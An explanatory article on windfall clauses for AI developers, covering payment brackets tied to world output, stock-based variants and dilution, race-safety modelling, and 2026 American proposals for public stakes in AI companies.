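# Windfall clauses for AI developers: shares of total wealth or claims on specific holdings

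## What a windfall clause is, and the forms its promise can take

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI developer, made in advance, to give away part of any extraordinarily large gains. In the best-known version, gains count as extraordinarily large when annual profits reach about 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Signing costs a developer little because it will probably never owe much. But a developer that ends up owning the machines that do most of the world's work could owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Proposals differ over whether the developer should hand over money, stock, a share of some named income or property, or a fraction of something larger than the company itself.

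### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). A company would distribute its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and anything above that would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral rule. Bostrom thought a company could adopt such a clause at almost no cost, since managers and investors ordinarily ignore outcomes that remote. He extended the idea to states, which could agree to share with everyone any output beyond, say, 90% of the world's total.

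Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, liked the proposal but did little with it for some years. They worried that directors, who must run a company in the interest of the company and its owners, might not be able to lawfully sign away profits on this scale. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe recalls taking up that question as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluding that American law allows them to.

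*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short conference paper that followed, defined the windfall as profits a company could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The promise had to be in force before any one company had a serious prospect of earning such profits. A long report, also titled *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), then worked out a payment formula, the legal case and several ways of distributing the money.

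Proponents want the promise made early because a developer that can already see the windfall coming knows what the clause will cost and has much less reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project time-sensitive. By 2026 private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. OpenAI was still burning through cash, so this valuation is not a windfall as the clause defines it. But Bostrom's argument from remoteness is harder to make about a company whose investors are paying for the chance of enormous profits.

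### The parties and the threshold

A windfall clause involves three parties. The developer, which the 2020 report calls the signatory, makes the promise. The distributor receives the payment, holds the legal right to it and passes the benefit on to the beneficiaries, the people it is meant to help. The distributor is needed partly because a contract requires another party who can sue to enforce it, and humanity as a whole cannot sue.

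The form of the distributor is fairly open. One sketch by O'Keefe and colleagues is a Windfall Trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees would manage property for every living person, all as equal beneficiaries. O'Keefe conceded in the Future of Life Institute interview that a single trust for eight billion people would be hard to run, and suggested one trust for every 100,000 people or so. In another sketch, a panel of experts would make grants to the projects that do most for human welfare, so most beneficiaries would never receive a payment directly. The American proposals of 2026, discussed below, limit the beneficiaries to the citizens of one country.

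A threshold of 1% of world output would have been roughly $860 billion in 2018, when output was about $85.8 trillion. Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company that year, earned $111 billion, or 0.13% of world output, and Apple came second with under 0.1%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%. Bostrom's trillion-dollar threshold is similar (1.2% of 2018 output), but unlike a percentage, it doesn't rise as the economy grows. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, a trillion dollars of profit would be a good year for a big company rather than a windfall.

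### Four things to settle

A windfall clause has to specify what triggers the obligation, which total it measures, what the developer hands over, and whom the promise binds.

Profits are the obvious trigger, but a company can lower the profits it reports by spending more or moving money around. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he increasingly favoured a trigger based on market value, the total price of the company's stock, because a company can less easily lower that and has little wish to. However, as the 2020 report acknowledges, a company with a high market value and no profits could owe a great deal and have no earnings to pay it from.

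Windfall clauses often involve two totals. One helps set the size of the payment, and the other, called the reference total, is the total of which the distributor gets a fraction. In the 2020 proposal, a formula called the windfall function sets the amount due by comparing the developer's profits with gross world product (GWP). The amount is a fraction of the developer's profits, so a developer that makes no profit owes nothing, however rich the rest of the world becomes. The reference total is therefore the developer's profits, and GWP is used only to calculate the fraction.

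The developer can hand over cash, stock, or a bond that converts into stock only if profits pass the threshold.

A windfall clause also has to specify which companies it binds. Otherwise, a company that has signed could book its profits in a subsidiary that has not, or split them among several subsidiaries so that none crosses the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company, extend the clause to all its subsidiaries and count their profits together. Those terms would cover the corporate group, but company law makes it harder to bind an outsider who buys the valuable part of the business.

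### Some company law

Stock is ownership of a company, divided into units. If Company A has issued 1,000 units and a distributor holds 10, the distributor owns 1% of the company. The data centres belong to Company A, so the distributor does not own 1% of each one.

A company owes each creditor a fixed or calculable sum. Its stockholders have a residual claim, which is a right to whatever is left after all prior claims. Suppose Company A closes down, sells everything for $80 million and owes its lenders $50 million. The lenders take $50 million and the stockholders divide the remaining $30 million. If the sale had raised only $40 million, the lenders would have taken all of it.

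If a windfall clause promises cash, the distributor is a creditor when a payment is due and is paid before the stockholders. Companies may pay dividends, the regular payouts to stockholders, only from what remains after allowing for liabilities, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a legally binding windfall obligation should count as one of those liabilities. If the clause promises stock, the distributor is paid after the creditors, but no formula caps what it can receive.

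Dilution is the fall in a holder's fraction of a company when the company issues new stock to others. If Company A issues another 250 units, the distributor will hold 10 units out of 1,250, and its share will fall from 1% to 0.8%. Dilution need not make a holder poorer, since a buyer who pays a fair price for new stock also makes the company richer. But stock given away for nothing transfers value from the existing holders to the recipient, and a clause that pays in new stock would work this way. Once the distributor has its stock, later issues can dilute its share too.

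Finally, a contract right can generally be enforced only against whoever made the promise, while a property right can also be enforced against later owners. If Company A promises the distributor half the income from a data centre and then sells the building to Company B, the distributor can sue Company A but will ordinarily have no case against Company B. If Company A had instead transferred half the ownership of the building to the distributor and recorded the transfer, Company B could only have bought the other half. Both rules have exceptions, but they explain why an outside buyer is a problem for a clause that is only a contract.

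### Proportional and specific claims

The main distinction is between proportional and specific claims. A proportional claim is a right to a fraction of some total, whatever that total turns out to contain, while a specific claim is a right to an identified thing, such as a particular patent, a data centre or the income from one product. Someone who will inherit a tenth of an estate has a proportional claim, and someone who will inherit the piano has a specific one. If the owner sells the piano and buys a boat, the first heir gets a tenth of the estate's value, which now includes the boat, but the second may get nothing.

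Some windfall clauses promise a claim that is proportional at one level and specific at another. Stock in a single developer is a proportional claim within the company. If the chatbot business collapses and a drug-discovery business replaces it, the stockholder's fraction covers the new business without anyone redrafting anything. Within the economy, the same stock is a specific claim, because the distributor has picked one company among thousands and the stock gives no share of wealth that goes to other companies. Similarly, a right to 5% of the sales of one AI model is proportional with respect to the model's customers, who may come and go, and specific with respect to the company, which may retire the model next year.

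Whether a windfall clause promises a proportional share or a specific claim depends on the total it is measured against, so it is more useful to compare clauses by how wide that total is. From narrowest to widest, the forms are a claim on one asset, on one revenue stream, on one company, on the AI sector, and on the whole economy. This order is approximate at the narrow end, because a patent that every AI company needed could earn more than most revenue streams.

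Several American proposals of 2026 illustrate the upper part of the range. None is a windfall clause in the strict sense, since they would not wait for a windfall and some would be compulsory, but they differ in how many companies the claim covers. The Decoder reports talks about OpenAI giving stock to the federal government for a fund that would pay citizens directly, though no terms have been set. That would be a claim on one company. *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* cites a Financial Times report that the holding could be 5%, worth about $43 billion, and adds that Anthropic, Google and Meta might each be asked for the same share. It was unclear whether any of them would agree, but each company that joined would bring the claim closer to one on the whole sector.

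Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law that would give the public a claim on the AI sector. According to Fortune (2026), his bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock to a public fund. A list of today's companies would soon be out of date, so the tax would also apply to new companies once they recorded $200 million in annual AI sales, according to a summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The summary also includes a requirement that large companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, so that the public would own part of the AI business only. Someone would therefore have to decide which businesses count as AI, a question that a claim on the whole economy avoids.

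OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in a policy paper that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates to 6 April. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* quotes the fund's aim as giving every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Such growth could occur in hospitals, farms and shipping companies as easily as in AI laboratories, so the phrase suggests a share of something wider than the AI sector's wealth, but it does not define the total.

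### Why the width matters

In a toy example, all the world's assets are worth $100 trillion. That includes $1 trillion for Company A, which has made a promise to the distributor, and $1 trillion for its rival, Company B. AI then adds $50 trillion of new value, all of it in one of the two companies, and the other company loses half its value.

| The distributor holds | Before | Gains arrive in Company A | Gains arrive in Company B |
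|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Company A | $10 billion | $510 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% of the economy | $1,000 billion | $1,495 billion | $1,495 billion |
| 0.01% of the economy | $10 billion | $14.95 billion | $14.95 billion |

If Company B wins, the holder of 1% of Company A loses half its money during the greatest boom in history, while the holder of 1% of the economy gains about $500 billion regardless of which company wins.

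That comparison makes the wide claim look too good, since 1% of the economy was worth a hundred times as much to begin with. The last row corrects for this by starting both claims at $10 billion. The wide claim still grows by half in either case, but if Company A wins, the narrow claim pays about 34 times as much. The table shows that under the narrow claim, how much the beneficiaries receive depends on whether the distributor has a promise from the winning company. It doesn't show which claim is the better buy, because investors who saw the boom coming would already have bid up the price of both companies.

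The distributor could avoid being left with the wrong company's promise by collecting promises from every company that might win. O'Keefe and colleagues hope for many signatories, but a company can refuse to sign, and one that thinks it is about to win has the strongest reason to refuse. If Company B refuses, Company A can't fill the gap by promising more. Company A can give away its own stock, income and buildings, but not 1% of an economy it doesn't own. If it promised to pay an equivalent sum, it would owe the most in the case where Company B had taken its business.

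## Cash payments set by profits relative to world output

A developer can give away a fraction of its own profits and base that fraction on the size of the world economy. Under the version O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, the developer pays cash once a year, and the windfall function sets the amount.

The advantages of cash are largely practical. A distributor can spend it at once on malaria prevention or on people who have lost their jobs, without having to find a buyer for a block of stock or guess which company will still be important in ten years. The developer's managers keep control of the business, which should make them more willing to sign. Anyone who has the company's accounts and a figure for world output can check the amount owed.

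### What the formula has to do

O'Keefe and colleagues give six criteria for a good windfall function. Outsiders should be able to easily verify what the developer owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy in the year of payment (scale-sensitivity), and it should be large enough to make a real difference to the unemployment and inequality that motivate the clause (adequacy). The developer should begin paying small sums before its profits reach windfall levels (pre-windfall commitment). Earning more should always leave the developer with more money after the payment (incentive alignment), and it should remain able to compete with companies that never signed (competitiveness).

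The small early payments serve as practice for a windfall. They let the distributor set up its procedures, and the interested parties argue about the money, while the sums are still small. A developer that has paid for years will also find it harder to claim in court that it never meant to be bound.

Adequacy and competitiveness conflict because a developer can't invest the money it pays out. To address this, a company would pay very little under the proposal until it is so far ahead that it can afford to pay a lot.

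### The brackets and two worked examples

O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative function resembles an income tax in that each rate applies only to the pre-tax profits inside its bracket.

| Profits as a percentage of GWP | Rate on profits in this bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% of profits |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% of profits |
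| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% of profits |

The 1% rate is close to what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so a developer with windfall profits would in effect pay corporate tax twice. The 50% rate is for a company that is hard to imagine, because a company with profits equal to 10% of world output and a profit margin of 20% would have revenue equal to half of world output.

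A developer with profits of 2% of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the last 1%. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of its profits. If GWP were $100 trillion a year, the developer would earn $2 trillion and pay $209 billion.

The second example is set in 2060, for which the OECD forecasts world output of $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A developer earns $5 trillion that year, just under 1.9% of world output. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion.

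### What happens when the rest of the world grows

World output is used only to set the profit brackets, so the brackets rise as the economy grows, and the clause continues to apply to companies that are enormous by the standards of their own time. Growth elsewhere in the economy therefore lowers the payment due on a given profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI could push output in 2060 above the forecast. Suppose AI doubled output to $536 trillion and the developer still earned $5 trillion. The developer's profits would be 0.93% of gross world product, so it would not reach the 20% bracket and would owe $44.64 billion, less than a tenth of the original sum. The income of someone with a right to a fixed fraction of world output would double.

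Whether this is a fault depends on what the clause is for. If it is meant to keep one company from becoming too rich and powerful relative to everyone else, it makes sense to ask less of a developer that is a smaller part of a richer world. If it is meant to let everyone share in the growth that AI brings, the formula is a poor fit, because that growth may be spread over a thousand companies whose profits each stay below 0.1% of world output.

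### The brackets today

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, so the 0.1% line for that year was about $118 billion. Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft each reported pre-tax profits above $118 billion for their 2025 financial years. No technology company exceeded the line in 2018. The IMF's April forecast for 2026 raises the line to $126 billion, and its October forecast, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), raises it to about $128 billion.

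A company owes very little when its profits first cross the threshold. One that made $150 billion in profit in 2025 would have owed 1% of the $32 billion above the threshold, or about $320 million. It would have needed profits of $1.18 trillion, nearly eight times as much, to reach the 20% bracket.

These results depend on which measure of world output the clause uses. Economists often adjust for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries, and with that adjustment the IMF's figure for 2025 is $210 trillion. The profit threshold would then have been $210 billion, and none of the three companies would have owed anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest naming a body such as the World Bank as the source of the figure, but the clause would also have to specify which of that body's measures to use.

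The function counts all of a company's profits, whether or not they come from AI. A company that works only on AI may have no profits. OpenAI, though valued at $850 billion, would owe nothing while it spends more than it earns. That is appropriate if the valuation turns out to be a mistake, but less clearly so if the company is already gaining a dominant position and reinvesting everything it earns.

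### Keeping profits low

A clause that took 20% of all profits once they passed 1% of GWP would give companies a strong reason to hold down the profits they report. If GWP were $100 trillion, a developer at the threshold would owe $200 billion for earning one more dollar. Under the brackets, it would owe 20 cents on that dollar. Its total obligation rises smoothly, so it has no reason to stay just below a threshold, and it always keeps at least half of each additional dollar before tax.

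This removes the cliff, but a developer can still lower its bill by reporting less profit. The company with $2 trillion of profit owes $209 billion. If it spends another $1 trillion on research, its reported profit falls to $1 trillion and its bill to $9 billion, a saving equal to a fifth of the extra research spending. If the research succeeds, the distributor should get some of this back from later profits, so often the money is only delayed. But a fast-growing developer might keep spending this way for many years, and spending that mainly serves the managers' own ambitions may never produce a profit.

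A trigger based on market value, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "especially promising", would be harder to manipulate, but a company without profits could still have to pay. OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion is 0.66% of GWP, which is $128 trillion. Under the same brackets, the company would owe 1% of the part above the threshold, or $7.2 billion. It would have to pay this while running at a loss, every year that the valuation held. The brackets would also need new numbers, because a company's market value is usually many times its annual profits.

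Companies that don't trade on a stock exchange pose a further difficulty, because their value is whatever a few investors agreed to at the last funding round. If those investors turn out to be wrong, the distributor will have collected a share of gains that never existed. Paying in new stock would spare the developer's cash, but it would change what the distributor owns. Profits are a more natural trigger for a promise of cash, since they at least indicate that the developer has something to pay with.

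### Are the rates too low?

Under the illustrative brackets, a company with profits of 2% of gross world product would keep about 90% of them before tax. Asking for a larger contribution is difficult because the clause is voluntary and directors have to be able to defend signing it.

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what signing would cost a developer. They imagined one in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and assumed it would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever. They discounted future payments by 10% a year, because investors value money less the later it arrives, and got an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars. The largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same dollars. The researchers' formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, but the usual method is to divide by 1.1, which gives about $1.08 billion. Signing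 is therefore somewhat more expensive than they estimated, though still affordable for a large company.

Doubling every rate would double that cost, which a developer with a 1% chance of a windfall could probably accept. Even at the original rates, a developer with a 10% chance would face ten times the cost, and more if the windfall were expected sooner. O'Keefe and colleagues consider asking less of developers that are more likely to succeed. This would help persuade them to sign, but the developers most likely to earn a windfall would then promise the least.

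High rates may also conflict with taxes. Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause counts profits before tax, while American law generally limits a company's deduction for donations to 10% of its taxable income. A developer with profits of 20% of GWP would owe 34% of them under the clause. If a government responded to the windfall with an 80% tax, the tax and the clause payment would together exceed the company's profits, even after the deduction. Larks calls this a curio and suggests counting profits after tax instead. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a suitable tax replace the payment, and an independent body would judge which taxes are suitable. They have in mind a broadly legitimate global tax, since a national one would mostly benefit one country's citizens.

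### Does the promise make a race safer?

Besides raising money, the clause might do some good before anyone pays anything, because a developer that must give away much of the prize has less reason to cut corners to win it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models this idea mathematically, extending an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

In the model, each developer has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that everyone avoids disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every developer. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how bad it finds a rival's victory on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. At an enmity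 of 0.5, a rival's safe win is worth half as much to a developer as its own.

When the developers know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader would like to be more careful, but its closest rival would then overtake it.

Now suppose every developer pledges the same fraction of the prize to good causes. What they think of those causes matters, so Bova and colleagues introduce "donation enmity", which expresses how bad a developer finds it for the pledged money to go where it is going. At 0, giving the money away is as good as keeping it. At 1, it is as bad as a disaster. If *e* is enmity, *p* the fraction pledged and *d* donation enmity, the developers behave as they would in a race without a clause where enmity was

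*e* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*).

If half the prize is pledged in the same race, with a donation enmity of 0.2, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to 0.65, because although it gives away half the prize, it is far more likely to survive to collect the rest.

Developers may want to join because a clause can make the race safer. In the base case, two developers have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If they choose before knowing their capabilities, each can expect a payoff of about 0.58 without a clause. If both pledge the entire prize, neither gains by racing, so safety is complete and each gets 1 minus its donation enmity. Bova and colleagues therefore find that the developers gain by pledging everything as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. This limit rises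 as the race becomes more dangerous, for example when there are more competitors. With enough competitors, a developer would gain by joining even if it disliked the good causes more than it disliked a rival's victory.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether developers would want to back out once they learned who was ahead. They conclude that this would rarely happen, but their model supports that conclusion less than they suggest. If the leader's advantage is at least as large as enmity, the leader can be perfectly safe and still win. It then gains nothing from the clause and would be better off without it, unless it valued the donations as highly as its own profits. In the base case, the chance of a lead that large is 56%. So a leader may well want to back out, and it stays in because of the law rather than its own interest.

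The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, that there is a single winner, and that the winner keeps its word. It further assumes that no one can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that a disaster hurts all the developers equally.

The main limitation for the 2020 design is that the pledge in the model is a flat and often very large fraction of the prize, whereas the illustrative brackets take about 10% from a developer with profits of 2% of GWP. In the example above, a 10% pledge raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.44, and guaranteeing complete safety requires a pledge of about 65%. A clause with the illustrative rates could still raise a great deal of money, but it would do little to slow a race.

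### Who gets to spend the money

Larks argues that the clause could make a race worse. The money is meant to be for the benefit of humanity, but that phrase is vague, and in practice the winner's managers might decide what it covers. A commenter summarized the argument with a numerical example, which Larks endorsed. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of the company has 10% of the profits to spend. If the clause takes half the profits, the chief executive has 5% to spend personally and another 50% to direct to charity. Someone with strong political interests might well prefer the arrangement with the clause, and would then have more reason to race.

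The losers would also have more to fear under the clause. Under ordinary ownership, a rival's chief executive probably holds some of the winner's stock through an index fund or a pension, and gains a little when the winner does. Under the clause, part of that gain would instead fund the causes of someone whose politics the executive may detest.

The model of Bova and colleagues can't represent this situation, because it uses the same donation enmity for winners and losers. Suppose instead that the winner values the donations as much as its own profits, and the losers dislike them as much as a rival's victory. The payoffs are then the same as they would be without a clause, so a pledge of any size has no effect on safety. If the losers dislike the donations even more than a rival's victory, the pledge makes the race more dangerous.

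One commenter objected that the 2020 report sends the money to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks replied that no company seemed to have set up such a binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of say over its make-up if one did. O'Keefe and colleagues lend some support to Larks's worry, since they suggest winning developers over by letting them influence the spending.

Another commenter asked whether board supervision would help. Larks thought it would prevent gross abuses such as buying yachts, but would leave managers free to choose among causes, especially at start-ups where the founders hold most of the votes or have filled the board with friends. A third suggestion was to let stockholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would weaken the chief executive's motive to race. But a stockholder who already gives to charity could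 cut their other donations by the same amount, in which case the clause would have no practical effect on them.

Larks's remedy is for all developers to name the same beneficiaries in advance. The suggestions include equal cash payments to everyone alive, a fund that buys stock across the whole world and never sells it, and some obvious jokes. Equal cash payments would be hard to organise, but the winning developer would have no say in where the money went. The windfall function could stay the same, as long as the developer can't change the distributor's instructions after it has won.

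## Stock in the company that makes the promise

A developer that reinvests everything it earns has little cash to give away, however valuable it becomes, but it can still issue stock. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a variant of their design in which the developer would issue new stock to a nonprofit distributor when its profits or market value passed a threshold. The distributor would own part of the business and receive its share of every later payout to stockholders, with no brackets or ceiling.

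A stockholder also has powerful allies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) considers who should own the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He argues that ordinary property rights may survive the upheaval from AGI better than a new institution would, partly because so many influential people depend on them. If the distributor owns the same kind of stock as pension funds and foreign governments, it will be hard for anyone to cancel its claim without threatening theirs.

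### Stock now or stock later

In the simplest version, the company gives the distributor the stock on signing. Issuing new units increases the total, so giving the distributor a fraction *f* of a company with *N* existing units takes *fN*/(1 − *f*) new ones. If the company has 1,000 units, a 5% share takes 52.6 new units, since 50 would be only 4.8% of the new total of 1,050. A half share takes 1,000 new units.

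If the company gives stock up front, the other stockholders bear the full cost from the first day, even though a windfall may never come. Directors could defend signing the cash clause because it was so cheap. They would find it easier to agree to give stock only if a windfall occurs.

An option is a right to buy stock at a fixed price. Say Company A is worth $100 billion and the distributor gets an option on 5% of it, at a price that values the whole company at $1 trillion. The distributor has no reason to use the option until the company has grown tenfold. If the company reaches $3 trillion, the distributor can pay $50 billion for stock worth $150 billion, or take the $100 billion difference in stock. Over several decades, though, inflation and ordinary growth might push the company's value past $1 trillion without a real windfall. The contract could deal with this by raising the option's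 price in line with GWP.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest another instrument, the contingent convertible bond. Banks sell bonds of this type that turn into stock when the bank gets into trouble. Under a windfall clause, the distributor would hold a bond that it could convert into stock only once the developer earned windfall profits.

Contracts like these are routine. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* lists several that the American government recently acquired, including warrants (options that a company issues on its own stock) for 5% of the mining company Lithium Americas.

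A single conversion threshold brings back the cliff that the cash brackets avoid. If investors value a company at 20 times its annual profits, 5% of the company is worth a year's profits. Managers of a company whose profits were about to reach 1% of GWP would have good reason to keep them just below that level. The clause could instead convert in small steps, say half a percent of the company for each additional tenth of a percent of GWP in profits. Conversion is also permanent, unlike a cash payment that stops when profits fall back. The distributor keeps its stock through a slump, though the stock may not be worth much by then.

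### Dilution

If the distributor holds 5% of the company and the company later sells new stock to investors, the distributor's share shrinks. After four funding rounds that each give the buyers 10% of the enlarged company, the distributor holds 5% × 0.9⁴, or about 3.3%.

OpenAI's funding shows how fast a holding can be diluted. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* reports that the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The buyers therefore got about 14% of the company, and a 5% holding from before the round would have fallen to 4.3%.

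The holder would not have been poorer. Before the new money arrived, the company was worth $730 billion and the holder's 5% was worth $36.5 billion. Afterwards, the company was worth $852 billion and the holder's stake, now 4.3%, was still worth $36.5 billion. But a distributor that told its beneficiaries they would get 5% of a developer's gains would have to explain why they were getting 3.3%.

### Who gets paid first

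O'Keefe and colleagues like stock partly because it would help a developer that has signed a windfall clause compete for investors. A promise of cash works like a tax on future profits, so investors may prefer a rival that has promised nothing. A developer that has promised stock could offer new investors preferred stock, whose holders receive a specified amount before ordinary stockholders receive anything. The new investors would then rank ahead of the distributor, so the clause would cost them little or nothing.

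The developer could use the same ranking to make the distributor's claim worthless. In the following example, a windfall has made all of Company A's stock worth $2 trillion, and the distributor's bond has converted into 10% of the ordinary stock.

| Preferred stockholders receive first | Left for ordinary stock | Distributor's 10% |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $2,000 billion | $200 billion |
| $100 billion | $1,900 billion | $190 billion |
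| $1,500 billion | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| $2,000 billion | nothing | nothing |

The second row shows ordinary start-up investing. Investors put in $100 billion and have the right to get it back before anyone else is paid. This right matters a great deal if the company fails but very little if it succeeds, so it would hardly affect a windfall clause. The lower rows are closer to what O'Keefe and colleagues describe, because in them the new stock would have a superior claim to the windfall profits themselves.

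A developer could reduce the value of the promised stock without acting in bad faith. Years before any windfall, Company A might sell the right to most of its profits above 1% of GWP for $10 billion and spend the money on chips. That might be a fair price if a windfall looked very unlikely at the time. The existing stockholders would benefit from the chips whether or not a windfall came. The distributor would receive stock only if one did, and most of the profits above 1% of GWP would then go to the buyer.

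O'Keefe and colleagues point out that managers would still owe legal duties to a distributor that held stock. Those duties should help if managers sold preferred stock to their friends for next to nothing. They would help much less here, because the company got a fair price and sold before the distributor owned any stock.

The usual anti-dilution terms would not solve the problem. Start-up investors commonly negotiate an adjustment that gives them more stock if the company later sells stock at a lower price than they paid. This would not help the distributor, because it paid nothing for its stock and the price rises in a windfall. A right to buy a proportionate part of each new issue would preserve the distributor's percentage only if it had the money to buy. Keeping 5% through OpenAI's March round would have cost $6.1 billion.

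The developer could instead promise free stock whenever the distributor's fraction fell below 5%. The other stockholders would then bear the $6.1 billion. A holder whose fraction *f* can never fall gains *f* of every dollar the company raises, so the promise makes raising capital slightly more expensive. Universities often accept a compromise when they take stock in start-ups that use their patents. Their percentage stays fixed until the company has raised an agreed sum, and after that they are diluted like everyone else.

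None of these terms affects ranking, so the distributor also needs a veto over new stock that ranks ahead of its own, or a cap on what such stock can collect first, perhaps the money invested plus a modest return. It should have this in writing because in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a company whose charter already allows for preferred stock can usually create a senior class without a separate vote of the holders who will rank below it. Alternatively, the clause could promise 5% of every class, measured on the day of conversion. This is the simplest solution, but new investors would again have to share their gains with the distributor, and the developer would lose some of the advantage that stock was supposed to have over cash.

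A cap seems the best of these terms because new investors would recover their money first, and the developer's existing owners, who chose to make the promise, would bear most of its cost.

### The American proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended payment in stock well before the current talks. In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that American companies above a certain value pay 2.5% of their market value each year in stock to a fund for all adult citizens. If the fund kept all the stock it received, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years. The fund would hold stock in large companies in every industry, a much wider claim than one on OpenAI alone.

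*OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the stake under discussion would go into something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil money, and that the deal might need an act of Congress. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) cites a report that Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025.

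OpenAI's wish that its rivals match the gift is partly self-interested, because if OpenAI gave alone, its investors would bear a cost that its rivals' investors would not. In July an unnamed source quoted in Investor.bg's *OpenAI е предложила на правителството на САЩ дял от 5% в компанията* said the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a government holding.

Officials also disagreed about where any AI stock should go. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put it into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the 5% only as a proposal Altman had discussed in July. OpenAI has been seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion,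 according to Bloomberg. At that valuation, the 5% would be worth about $70 billion, up from about $43 billion in March.

Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make companies issue stock until the Treasury held half. By the formula above, each company would have to double its number of units. The Treasury would receive half of every class, so a company could not sell preferred stock that ranked ahead of the public's shares without giving the public an equal amount of it. A company that handed over too little would owe 60% instead of 50%.

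The bill would also keep the Treasury's half from shrinking. Each time a company sold a unit to an investor or gave one to an employee, it would owe the Treasury another. If a new investor bought 10% of the company, the whole 10% would come from the other private owners, whose stake would fall from 50% to 40%. They would lose a fifth of their stake, compared with a tenth in an ordinary sale of the same size. Protecting any fixed public percentage from dilution makes it more expensive to raise money, and at 50% the effect is large.

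In an interview for AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), Sanders said "We're not going to lose any money", even if the bubble burst. The government would have paid nothing for the stock, but a fund that fell from $7 trillion to $3 trillion would still have lost $4 trillion of public property, and citizens who had come to rely on its payments would notice the loss.

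The payments depend on companies having cash to distribute, so the public could own valuable stock for a long time before receiving money from it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could give everyone in America more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. The bill would not require the fund to sell stock to make these payments. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, while acknowledging that many AI companies make no profit. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

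When Sanders introduced the bill in June, TAG24 gave it virtually no chance of passing. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but the bill lapses when the old Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

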